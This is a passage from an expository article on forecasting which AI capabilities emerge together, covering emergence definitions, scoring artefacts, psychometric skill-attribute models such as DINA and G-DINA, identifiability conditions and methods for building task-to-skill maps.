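# Forecasting which AI capabilities will emerge together from the skills they share

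## What it means for AI capabilities to emerge together

AI capabilities emerge together when a system becomes able to do several kinds of task at about the same stage of its development. A capability here means what a model can reliably do on a class of tasks, whether or not it tends to do it. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but seldom write one.

The idea that capabilities emerge together matters mostly for forecasting. Developers of large language models can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but much less well which new tasks it will be able to do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats that combination as a source of risk, because developers can easily buy progress but have trouble anticipating its dangers. If some capabilities depend on the same underlying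 skill, the emergence of one is evidence about the others.

A school arithmetic test can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The test is a benchmark, and each question, marked right or wrong, is an item. Some questions require carrying a digit from one column to the next. A teacher who sees a child get 23 + 14 right but both 27 + 15 and 38 + 46 wrong can guess that the child hasn't learned to carry. Carrying is a latent skill, which means that nobody observes it directly and the teacher infers it from the pattern of answers. When the child learns it, several items change from wrong to right in the same week, and adding up a shopping bill probably gets easier too.

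A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them by having the network predict text. Model scale means the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training, counted in basic arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A training checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Testing successive checkpoints tracks how one model changes during training, whereas testing at different scales compares separate models.

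### Three different events

Researchers use "emerging together" for three things that can come apart.

Scores may correlate across trained models, so that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on another. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a large analysis by Sun and Wang, who compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores on broad tests of reasoning and knowledge correlated most strongly with the other scores. Scores for mathematical reasoning and truthfulness were more independent, and sometimes correlated negatively with general reasoning. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, so scores can correlate even when no capability appears suddenly.

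Scores may also rise at the same model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters) and Google's LaMDA until about 10²³ (68 billion). At around the same scale, models also began to transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. This is coarse evidence of joint emergence, because the next GPT-3 model above 13 billion parameters had 175 billion, and tasks that become solvable at different sizes within that gap would all appear to emerge at 175 billion. The paper lists four- and five-digit addition, the 57-subject exam benchmark MMLU and a task about directions on a text grid all at that size.

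Finally, scores may jump at the same point in a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training. Before the change, the models could barely use earlier text in the prompt to improve their predictions. Many tasks draw on this ability, which is known as in-context learning.

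The model size at which a capability appears is a poor guide to when it appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the open Pythia models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models could continue a repeated string by the end of training, but they had learned to do so at different steps, a difference that a table of capabilities by model size would not show.

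Two tasks can emerge at different times even when they share the same content. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts, each asked in six question formats, through 105 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. If the model kept each fact in one common store, it should answer in a given format as soon as it was competent in that format and could retrieve the fact in another. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, the model still could not answer by the expected checkpoint. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share was 50.3%. Reasoning skills may transfer better than facts, but the result is a reason not to assume that tasks with the same content will emerge together.

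Two capabilities can also emerge together without their scores being correlated across finished models. Suppose scores on two tasks jump at the same step in every training run, and every finished model then scores about 95% on both. The scores barely vary between models, so a study of finished models would find no link between the tasks.

### Defining emergence

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extending the trend from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Most later work starts from this definition, but usage remains loose. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds the word applied both to sudden jumps in accuracy and to any ability the model was not explicitly trained for.

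Wei's definition concerns one ability at a time. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) had already recorded the observation that several skills tend to appear at roughly the same time, and Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, built that observation into the definition itself. On their account a capability is emergent, as data, computation or parameters grow, if three conditions hold:

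1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability.
2. Several tasks show nonlinear improvement simultaneously.
3. The model acquires a structure underlying the process that generates its data, this structure is instrumental to learning the capability, and progress on the capability correlates directly with learning the structure.

A language's syntax is one such structure. A model that has learned it should improve on every task that requires coherent sentences, and Lubana and colleagues observed something similar in models trained on a small artificial language. They write that "what is emergent is a structure," which an observer sees as a change in capabilities.

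The third condition is the most important, because without it any two tasks that happen to be equally hard would qualify. It is also the hardest to check, since Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal. Berti and colleagues apply a comparable standard, which requires an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. They report that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

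The definition also leaves open how close in time "simultaneously" is. A forecaster has to settle that in advance, starting by defining each task's emergence point as the first model size or checkpoint at which the score on that task passes a stated threshold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) defines emergence points by training step. Two or more tasks then co-emerge if their emergence points are closer together than one would expect from their separate difficulties and general progress. The comparison with an expected gap is essential because two easy tasks will both appear early whether or not they have anything in common.

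### Jumps that come from the scoring

An emergence point depends on how a capability is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that some scores jump even when the underlying improvement is steady. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the benchmark gives credit only if all *L* digits are right. If errors are independent, the score is about *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gives scores of about 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. For a ten-digit answer, the same improvement raises the score from under 1% to 35%, so the smaller models look incapable on a chart.

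Several results support this. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden rise became gradual. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

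The objection is more serious for joint emergence than for a single task. Two unrelated tasks that are both scored by exact match on five tokens will seem to start improving sharply at the same point whenever their per-token accuracies are similar.

A pass mark can create the same illusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a latent score rises smoothly but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1. In an invented example, two tasks have an average probability of a correct answer that rises in a straight line over six checkpoints.

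| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Task B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With a pass mark of 0.75, both tasks go from fail to pass at checkpoint 6, so they appear to emerge together. With a pass mark of 0.40, the same model first passes task A at checkpoint 2 and task B at checkpoint 4.

The remedy is to publish the underlying scores and repeat the analysis at several thresholds. Elhelo and colleagues repeated theirs at thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of facts that missed their expected checkpoint changed little (50.9%, 47.9% and 49.2%). In the larger model it varied more (44.7%, 50.3% and 33.5%), although the strictest threshold left only about two-thirds as many pairs to test. Misses were common at every threshold, but the exact rate for the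 larger model is much less certain.

Later work with continuous measures showed that scoring does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, by the probability the model gave to the correct option. Performance still stayed at chance until a certain point in training, then rose. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, also found a sharp rise on MMLU under the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Within single training runs, Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token stay very small and then jump from one checkpoint to the next. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*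 (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time.

Continuous measures also have faults. Lubana and colleagues point out that if the right answer is 21, counting digit errors treats 22 and 11 as equally good, though 22 is far closer. A smooth curve under such a measure may be poor evidence of whether the model is learning to add.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explain how both sides could find support. They trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds at each size, and found that the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even under a continuous error measure. As models grew, the proportion of successes rose gradually, but a curve drawn from one run per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on the seed. The jump in an individual run may therefore be real even though the chance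 of success changes smoothly with size. Most published scaling curves show one run per size, so an apparent joint jump in them is a single draw from a distribution that nobody has measured.

The scoring objection therefore holds for many of the early claims, especially those about long exact-match answers, and fails as a general explanation.

### Rival causes of a joint improvement

If two scores still rise together under a continuous measure, at least four causes could explain it, and they lead to different forecasts.

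A shared skill would justify predicting one capability from another because it would be a cause of both. Baherwani and colleagues give good evidence of an underlying skill, though only for one task at a time. To continue a repeated string, a model relies on attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied these patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump in performance into the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. If a second task depended on the same patterns, we would expect it to improve at the same point, regardless of the training step at which the jump occurred.

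Capabilities can also emerge together because a model is improving in general, even if they share no specific skill. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, scores on MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K rose above chance when the pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2. These four benchmarks differ in language, subject and form of answer. They may require a common skill, or they may be about equally hard for a model that is getting better at everything. Du and colleagues lean towards difficulty as the reason these four behaved differently from the eight other benchmarks, which improved from the start. If difficulty is the reason, models should begin to beat chance on any new task of similar difficulty at the same loss, whatever skills it requires.

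Scores in unrelated subjects can rise together when the tests share an answer format. On multiple-choice tests, a model has to learn to give the letter of the right option as well as know the answer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two abilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*.

Shared training data is the easiest cause to mistake for a property of the capability itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models and found that, for equal computation, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The advantage vanished on both benchmarks when the researchers trained every model further on the same task-related examples, which suggests that the newer models had mostly been trained on more material resembling the tests. A forecaster who saw only the original scores might have concluded that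 two capabilities were advancing together. Among the older models, the extra training also lowered the emergence point on MMLU, where scores begin to rise, from about 10²² FLOPs to about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 examples.

These causes can act at the same time, and new training data may itself teach a shared skill. The most helpful comparison is between tasks that need the suspected skill and tasks that do not, matched for difficulty, answer format and exposure in training. If performance improves together on both groups, the skill does not help explain the improvement.

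## How skill-attribute models predict joint success and failure

To compare tasks that need a suspected skill with tasks that do not, a forecaster has to write down which tasks need which skills. Psychometricians use a task-to-skill map called a Q-matrix, which has a row for each task and a column for each skill. An entry of 1 means the task needs the skill. A skill-attribute model (in psychometrics, a cognitive diagnosis model) adds a rule for calculating the probability that a test-taker will answer correctly from the skills they have.

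In hypothetical task A, a language model reads a short Python program and states what it prints. In hypothetical task B, it reads a ledger and works out the closing balance. Suppose both tasks require tracking quantities that change from line to line, but A also requires knowing Python and B also requires knowing the rules of bookkeeping.

| Task | Skill 1: tracking quantities | Skill 2: Python | Skill 3: bookkeeping |
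|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each skill is either present or absent, so a language model has one of eight possible skill profiles.

### DINA: every required skill is needed

The simplest rule is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Later work usually takes it from Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions*. It gives the probability that language model *i* answers item *j* correctly as

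P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = (1 − sⱼ)^ηᵢⱼ × gⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ)

- Xᵢⱼ is the scored answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
- ηᵢⱼ (eta) is the ideal response. It is 1 if the language model has every skill the item needs, and 0 if it lacks even one.
- sⱼ is the slip rate, the chance of a wrong answer from a language model that has all the required skills.
- gⱼ is the guess rate, the chance of a right answer from one that lacks at least one of them.

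The ideal response is the product of αᵢₖ^qⱼₖ over every skill *k*, where αᵢₖ is 1 if the language model has the skill and 0 if it doesn't, and qⱼₖ is the entry in the map. A skill the item does not need has an exponent of 0, so its factor is 1 and does not affect the product. If the model lacks a skill the item needs, that skill's factor is 0, which makes the product 0.

Since η is always 0 or 1, the formula has only two possible values. With slip and guess rates of 10%, a language model that can track quantities and knows Python gets task A right 90% of the time. Every other language model, including one that knows Python but can't track quantities, gets it right 10% of the time.

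DINA's assumption that solving an item takes every skill listed for it is strong, but reasonable for some material. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, chose DINA for a mathematics benchmark because multi-step problems often need several skills at once. Henson, Templin and Willse (2009), in *Defining a Family of Cognitive Diagnosis Models Using Log-Linear Models*, point out that the map from items to skills also assumes that everyone solves an item by the same strategy. This assumption fails when a language model has memorised the answer.

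DINA also assumes that answers to different items are independent once the skill profile is fixed, so any association between tasks A and B must come from the skills. If scores on the two tasks rise together because the tasks share an answer format, and the map has no column for that format, fitting DINA may wrongly attribute the association to a skill.

The same assumption lets a forecaster infer missing skills from failures. Suppose that half of all language models have each skill, independently of the others, and that the slip and guess rates are both 10%. A wrong answer on task A raises the chance that a language model lacks skill 1 from 50% to 64%, and raises the chance that it lacks skill 2 by the same amount. If it also gets task B wrong, the chance that it lacks skill 1 rises to 76%, because lacking that skill would explain both failures.

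### Rules that let one skill stand in for another

Some items can be solved in more than one way. DINO, the "or" counterpart of DINA, keeps the slip and guess rates but sets the ideal response to 1 if a test-taker has at least one of the listed skills. *Measurement of psychological disorders using cognitive diagnosis models* (2006) introduced it for diagnosing pathological gamblers. DINO would suit a sum that a language model can do either by working through the digits or by writing a line of code.

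G-DINA, which de la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, proposed, covers both cases and those in between. For an item that needs two skills, the probability of a correct answer is

β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

Here β₀ is the probability with neither skill, β₁ and β₂ are the changes from having each skill alone, and β₁₂ is the extra change from having both. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero gives DINA, because only the combination then helps. With 10% slips and guesses, DINA has β₀ = 0.1 and β₁₂ = 0.8. DINO has the same β₀, with β₁ = β₂ = 0.8 and β₁₂ = −0.8, so having both skills is no better than having one. G-DINA's flexibility requires more parameters. An item that needs three skills has eight under G-DINA and two under DINA. De la Torre's framework includes a statistical test of whether a simpler rule fits the data as well for each item.

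If β₁₂ is zero, each skill helps by the same amount regardless of which other skills are present. Henson and colleagues call such a rule compensatory, although they define it on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Most of the familiar alternatives to skill-attribute models are compensatory too. Rupp and Templin (2008) explain in *Unique Characteristics of Diagnostic Classification Models* that in standard factor analysis and item response theory with several abilities, a surplus of one ability can make up for a deficit in another. A language model that was superb at Python could then pass task A despite a weak grasp of changing quantities, but under DINA no amount of skill at Python would make up for that weakness.

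### When a shared skill makes two tasks jump together

The choice of rule strongly affects whether tasks emerge together. Suppose a language model acquires the three skills one at a time during training and never loses them. Under DINA, a task becomes solvable when the model acquires the last of the task's required skills. Task A therefore emerges once the model has skills 1 and 2, and task B once it has skills 1 and 3. The two tasks emerge at the same time only if the model acquires skill 1 last.

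If the language model learns to track quantities last, after Python and bookkeeping, its success rate on both tasks rises from 10% to 90% at the same checkpoint. If it learns tracking first, neither rate changes at that point. Task A's rate rises later, when the model learns Python, and task B's rises when it learns bookkeeping. If it learns Python, then tracking, then bookkeeping, task A's rate rises with tracking and task B's with bookkeeping.

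So sharing a skill is not enough. The shared skill has to be the last missing skill of both tasks.

The same reasoning works for longer lists of skills. Two tasks emerge together if they share the last skill to arrive among all the skills that either task needs. If every order of arrival were equally likely, the probability of this would be the number of shared skills divided by the number of distinct skills on the two lists. For tasks A and B, that is one in three. For two tasks that need ten skills each and share nine, it is nine in eleven, or 82%. Real skills do not arrive in random order, so these figures are only benchmarks, and a forecast needs evidence about the order.

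Under DINO the prediction reverses, because a task emerges when the AI learns the first of its required skills rather than the last. Under a compensatory rule, learning the shared skill raises the probability of success on both tasks, whether the AI learns it before or after the other skills. In the version below, the probability of success is 10% with neither required skill, 50% with one and 90% with both.

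| Arrival of skill 1 | DINA | DINO | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No change yet; the tasks jump separately later | Both jump together | Both rise from 10% to 50% together |
| Between the other two | One task jumps, the other waits | One task has already jumped, the other jumps now | One rises from 50% to 90%, the other from 10% to 50% |
| Last | Both jump together | No change; both jumped earlier | Both rise from 50% to 90% together |

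A forecaster who knows which skills each task needs but assumes the wrong rule for combining them can therefore predict the wrong time for tasks to emerge together. The table also suggests how to tell the rules apart. If a language model gains a skill and the tasks that need it partly improve, regardless of which other skills the model has, DINA is the wrong rule for those tasks.

### What a shared skill looks like across finished models

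Most benchmark data consist of one score per finished language model and don't show the order in which the model acquired its skills. If two tasks share a skill, their scores should still be correlated across language models, and DINA predicts how strongly.

Suppose again that half of all language models have each skill, independently. A quarter have both skills needed for task A, and a quarter have both needed for task B. Because the tasks share skill 1, one model in eight can do both, compared with one in sixteen if they shared no skills. The covariance of the ideal responses is 1/8 − 1/16 = 0.0625, and each response has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.33.

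Slips (failing despite having the required skills) and guesses (succeeding without them) weaken the correlation between tasks. At rates of 10% each, having the required skills raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.8 instead of 1. This multiplies the covariance by 0.64, reducing it from 0.0625 to 0.04. The share of correct answers on each task is 30%, with a variance of 0.21, so the observed answers correlate at only 0.19, even though the tasks share half their skills and the map of which skills each task requires is exactly right.

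The result depends heavily on how common each skill is.

| Share of models with skill 1 | Share with skill 2, and with skill 3 | Correlation of ideal responses | Correlation of observed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.58 |

When 95% of language models already have skill 1, it adds little to the correlation between the two tasks. Both tasks need the skill as much as before, but it no longer distinguishes most models from one another. With a single item per task, distinguishing an observed correlation of 0.03 from zero would take more than 4,000 language models, compared with about 110 for a correlation of 0.19. Adding items averages out slips and guesses, but can only raise the correlation to 0.05. Including weaker language models or earlier checkpoints works better, because some of them still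 lack the skill.

A very rare skill is nearly as hard to detect, because when only 5% of language models have skill 1, most of the correct answers on both tasks are guesses.

The last row of the table corresponds to the case of the last missing skill, but across finished models. Nearly every language model has the Python and bookkeeping skills, so success on both tasks depends on tracking quantities, and the correlation is high. These calculations treat skills as independent, but language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. That would produce a correlation between A and B even if the two tasks shared no skills.

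### Adding growth

The classic skill-attribute models are static. They describe how common each skill profile is in a population at one time, but not how a test-taker moves from one profile to another. The arrival times used above are an addition to these models. A model of growth has to specify when skills arrive, whether a language model can lose them, and whether some skills must come before others.

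Prerequisites among skills can settle a forecast by themselves. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, note that when one skill is a prerequisite for another, some skill profiles cannot occur. If tracking quantities were a prerequisite for both Python and bookkeeping, an AI would always learn it before them, and under DINA learning it could never make performance on tasks A and B jump together. If tracking quantities instead required both Python and bookkeeping, an AI would always learn it last, and the two tasks would always emerge at the same point.

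Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a very simple process for the arrival times. A composite task, one built by chaining simpler tasks, needs *n* basic abilities. At each training step the network has a probability *p* of learning each ability it lacks. The chance that it has a particular ability after *t* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the chance that it has all of them is

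(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, the chance of having a single ability passes 50% after about 70 steps. The chance of having every ability a composite task needs passes 50% after about 200 steps for 5 abilities, 270 for 10 and 340 for 20. Doubling the number of abilities from 10 to 20 delays the task by only about 70 steps, so many composite tasks should become solvable within a fairly short stretch of training. For each composite task, this chance also stays low for many steps before it climbs. With five abilities, it is about 1% at step 50, 10% at step 100 and 49% at step 200.

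The formula assumes that the network learns each skill independently and never forgets one. For tasks A and B, it makes each of the three skills equally likely to be learned last, so performance on the two tasks would jump together in about a third of training runs.

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on a small diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving out some combinations, and then tested it on the missing ones. The network got shapes and sizes roughly right by about the fourth pass through the data, but it remained biased towards red, the more common colour, until about the tenth. Only around the fortieth pass could it draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two respects from every training image. The score for the whole picture rose when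 the network learned colour, the last missing skill.

That score is a product of three probabilities, so some of its sharpness comes from the scoring, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. But the separate measure for colour also stayed poor until late in training, which is better evidence for the idea than the combined curve.

The same experiments show where the assumptions fail. In one version, the training pictures included every concept but in unhelpful combinations. The network drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training did not fix this. Seeing every concept was not enough for the network to combine them correctly, which is a problem for a rule that says a full set of skills guarantees success apart from slips. When the researchers added some of the missing combinations to the training data, the network lost concepts it had already learned.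 On photographs of faces, the predicted order held only partly, and an imbalance between men and women in the data disrupted it. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* starts from the loss and does not model individual training steps. It treats language as a collection of short texts, each requiring a fixed number of skills drawn at random from a very long list. Multiple-choice questions test whether the language model has understood each text. Competence on a skill is the share of correct answers on texts that require it, and competence on a pair of skills is the share on texts that require both.

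The theory's central assumption is that errors on the comprehension questions closely track the excess loss, the part of the prediction error that remains after subtracting the unpredictability of language itself. Because the skills in each text are drawn at random, the errors cannot be heavily concentrated on many skills, so most skills must have an error rate not far above the average. A typical guarantee has the form "at least 80% of skills have a competence of at least 84%".

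The proof extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs by joining texts two at a time. A joined text counts as an error if either half contains one, so the error rate at most doubles. Halving the excess loss brings the error rate back to what it was for single texts, so the original guarantee then holds for pairs. Under the scaling law used in the paper, making both the language model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. One such increase therefore extends the original guarantee to pairs of skills, and a second extends it to combinations of four.

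These are lower bounds, so real progress could be faster. The main limitation for a forecaster is that they are also averages. The guarantee covers most combinations without identifying which, and the theory cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular field such as mathematics or finance. It also describes gradual improvement, without jumps. The theory explains why a falling loss should improve performance on many combined tasks at around the same time, which is close to the explanation from general progress. It gives no reason to expect tasks A and B in particular to improve together.

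*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) obtains a sharp transition by adding prerequisites and a rule for combining skills. A language model can combine two skills once it has all their prerequisites and has seen the two together often enough in training. If it can combine skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, the theory assumes that it can also combine 1 with 3. As training grows, these links suddenly join into one large network, and most pairs of skills at that level become combinable at about the same time. Tasks could then emerge together without a shared last missing skill, because the model already had the skills but could not combine them. This result depends heavily on the chaining assumption, and the diffusion model that could not separate small circles from small triangles is a reason to doubt that the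 assumption always holds.

### When the answers determine the skills

A forecast based on the last missing skill needs estimates of who has which skill, and sometimes no quantity of data can supply them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two sets of parameter values give the same probabilities to every pattern of answers. For DINA, with a known map and a population in which every skill profile occurs, Gu and Xu proved in 2017 that three conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

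1. For each skill, some item needs that skill and no other.
2. After setting aside one such item per skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the map.
3. At least three items need each skill.

*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) showed that the same conditions are necessary and sufficient even when the map itself has to be estimated from the answers.

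Tasks A and B alone fall well short of the conditions. Adding one single-skill item for each skill satisfies the first two, but Python and bookkeeping then appear in only two items each. A sixth item that needs both of them but not tracking, such as spotting a misnamed account in a Python script, completes the set. In a simulation that used this map, with slip and guess rates of 20%, the mean squared error in the estimated profile shares fell from 0.027 with 400 test-takers to 0.005 with 2,000.

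Gu and Xu also worked through a case in which the data cannot determine the model's parameters. Of ten items, one needed only the first of two skills, one needed only the second, and eight needed both. They simulated 100,000 test-takers and found two sets of estimates that fitted equally well, both with a log-likelihood of −571,659.1708. One set put the guess rates of the two single-skill items at 20% and 20%, the other at 32% and 5%. The eight combined items cannot distinguish a test-taker with one skill from a test-taker with none. Only the other two items can, and they provide four equations for five unknown quantities, so more test-takers would not help. A benchmark made up almost entirely of hard composite problems has the same weakness, because failing a composite problem does not reveal which skills are missing.

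Generic identifiability is a weaker standard that allows identification to fail only at exceptional parameter values. If two items need only the first skill and two need only the second, the third condition fails, but the answers still determine the parameters unless the two skills are exactly independent in the population. Dependence helps because items that measure one skill also carry information about the other. When Gu and Xu simulated populations in which the skills were nearly independent, the estimates improved much more slowly with sample size.

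Under this weaker standard, G-DINA does not need single-skill items, but if the map is unknown, at least three items must still require each skill. Gu and Xu show that the standard is met if the items include two separate sets, each with a different item to match to every skill it requires, and if every skill is also required by at least one item outside both sets.

Even in an identifiable model, the skills have no names. Reordering the columns of the map doesn't change the predicted answers, so the data can show that tasks A and B share a skill but not that the skill is "tracking quantities". Henson and colleagues add that changing the map in any way changes what the skills mean, at least slightly, even if their labels stay the same.

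Knowing how common each profile is in a population also differs from knowing one language model's profile. Gu and Xu point out that with a fixed set of items, individual profiles remain uncertain no matter how many test-takers are tested. Determining a profile with near certainty requires more items per skill. If a language model has a 50% chance of having a skill, and the slip and guess rates are each 10%, one correct answer on an item that needs only that skill raises the chance to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

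## Building a task-to-skill map and testing its fit to benchmark answers

The calculations for tasks A and B assumed the task-to-skill map was known. For a real benchmark, someone has to decide which skills each item needs, and there may be hundreds or thousands of items. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes this step, rather than the statistical modelling, as the barrier to using skill-attribute models at scale.

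Errors in the map carry over into the forecast. If tasks A and B both require "tracking quantities" but the map lists that skill only for A, a skill-attribute model can explain a correlation between the tasks only through a tendency for language models with the skills listed for one to have the skills listed for the other. The skill-attribute model may fit the benchmark answers well and still leave out the shared skill that could make the two tasks emerge together.

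### Expert lists

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made their map by hand for FinCDM, the framework in *From Scores to Skills*. They took 70 concepts from the outline of the Chinese exam for certified public accountants. Three annotators (an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor) wrote three questions for each concept, 210 in all. The two who had not written a question reviewed it and then labelled it independently. All three discussed any disagreement. Agreement on which concept each question tested was 0.937, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

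The main requirement is people's time, and a benchmark of 10,000 items would take almost fifty times as much. Labelling an existing benchmark avoids the need to write new items, but may leave some skills with too few. Kuang and colleagues labelled 101 accounting questions from an older finance benchmark and found that they covered 38 of the 70 concepts, with one concept coming up 13 times.

High agreement is also weak evidence that the labels are the right kind. Concepts such as "lease" and "long-term investment decisions" are topics rather than skills. A language model might fail questions on both because it cannot discount future payments, a shared skill that could make the two capabilities emerge together. A map with a column for each topic but none for discounting would represent the two failures as unrelated.

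### Labels written by a language model

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of experts to list two to four skills for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and IFEval (following instructions about form, such as word counts). They told the model not to use labels like "problem solving" or any label that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark's items.

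Labeling the items produced 13,276 different labels, more than there were items, and the average label applied to about two items. Labels this narrow can hardly link one task to another, so Arda and colleagues merged those with similar meanings into 100 clusters, which became the skills.

Merging made some clusters too broad. One cluster, "truthfulness of nested statements", covers 1,880 items, a fifth of the total. It contains puzzles about chains of liars, but also a question about who caused an outcome. Other clusters are very small, and 36% have fewer than ten items. Some cluster names describe a topic that the reasoning doesn't need. For example, the "quadratic formula" cluster includes a problem that gives ranges for *a* and *b* and asks for the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a*. Solving it requires some care with signs but no quadratics.

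Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 skill-question pairs covering all 100 skills, and by majority vote accepted 652 of them (83.6%). They judged whether each question needed the skill assigned to it, but not whether it also needed a skill that the map left out. For a forecast based on when the last missing skill arrives, omitting a needed skill is a worse error than assigning an unneeded one, because the omitted skill may be the last to arrive.

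A further experiment suggests that the labels depend a good deal on what the labeling model is shown. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the question, its labels from two separate runs overlapped by 0.73 (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either). When one run also included the worked solution, the overlap fell to 0.37. A second language model compared these two sets of labels blind and rated neither set better overall. Two procedures that seem equally reasonable can therefore produce quite different maps, and a forecaster who uses one should know what the other would predict.

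*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used experts' time more selectively. A language model proposed abilities for each item, domain experts reviewed and revised the whole list, and the model then matched items to the revised list. The experts also checked a random 10% of the model's proposals and matches. For mathematics, this gave 35 abilities, divided into knowledge (algebra, geometry) and six cognitive processes, such as "critical reasoning and debugging".

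Separating knowledge from process is the most direct remedy for labels that only name a topic, but it carries a risk because one of the six processes is "multi-step problem solving". If nearly every hard item needs that skill, its column in the map will nearly match a list of the hard items, and we can't use any set of answers to distinguish the skill from general ability on hard items.

### Clusters of similar questions

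Another option is to skip the labels and group the questions themselves. Liu and colleagues did this for 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH. They converted each problem and its solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped problems with similar lists into 28 clusters of at least ten. Gemini 3 Pro then summarised the skill behind each cluster, and the researchers checked its summaries against characteristic keywords.

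This takes little labour, but it needs written solutions, and the resulting map is crude. Each item belongs to exactly one cluster, so the map never assigns an item two skills and DINA has no skills to combine. The procedure also discouraged clusters that crossed MATH's seven official subject categories, and none did, so a skill common to algebra and number theory could not appear in such a map. Questions that look alike may also need different reasoning. For example, a problem about the areas of a hundred concentric circles ended up under "triangle inequality".

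### Correcting the map with the answers

Liu and colleagues treated these clusters as a first guess, which they then revised using the answers of 2,765 language models. Their algorithm tries each entry of the map as 0 and as 1, and compares how well the two versions account for the answers. The log-odds of a 1 are

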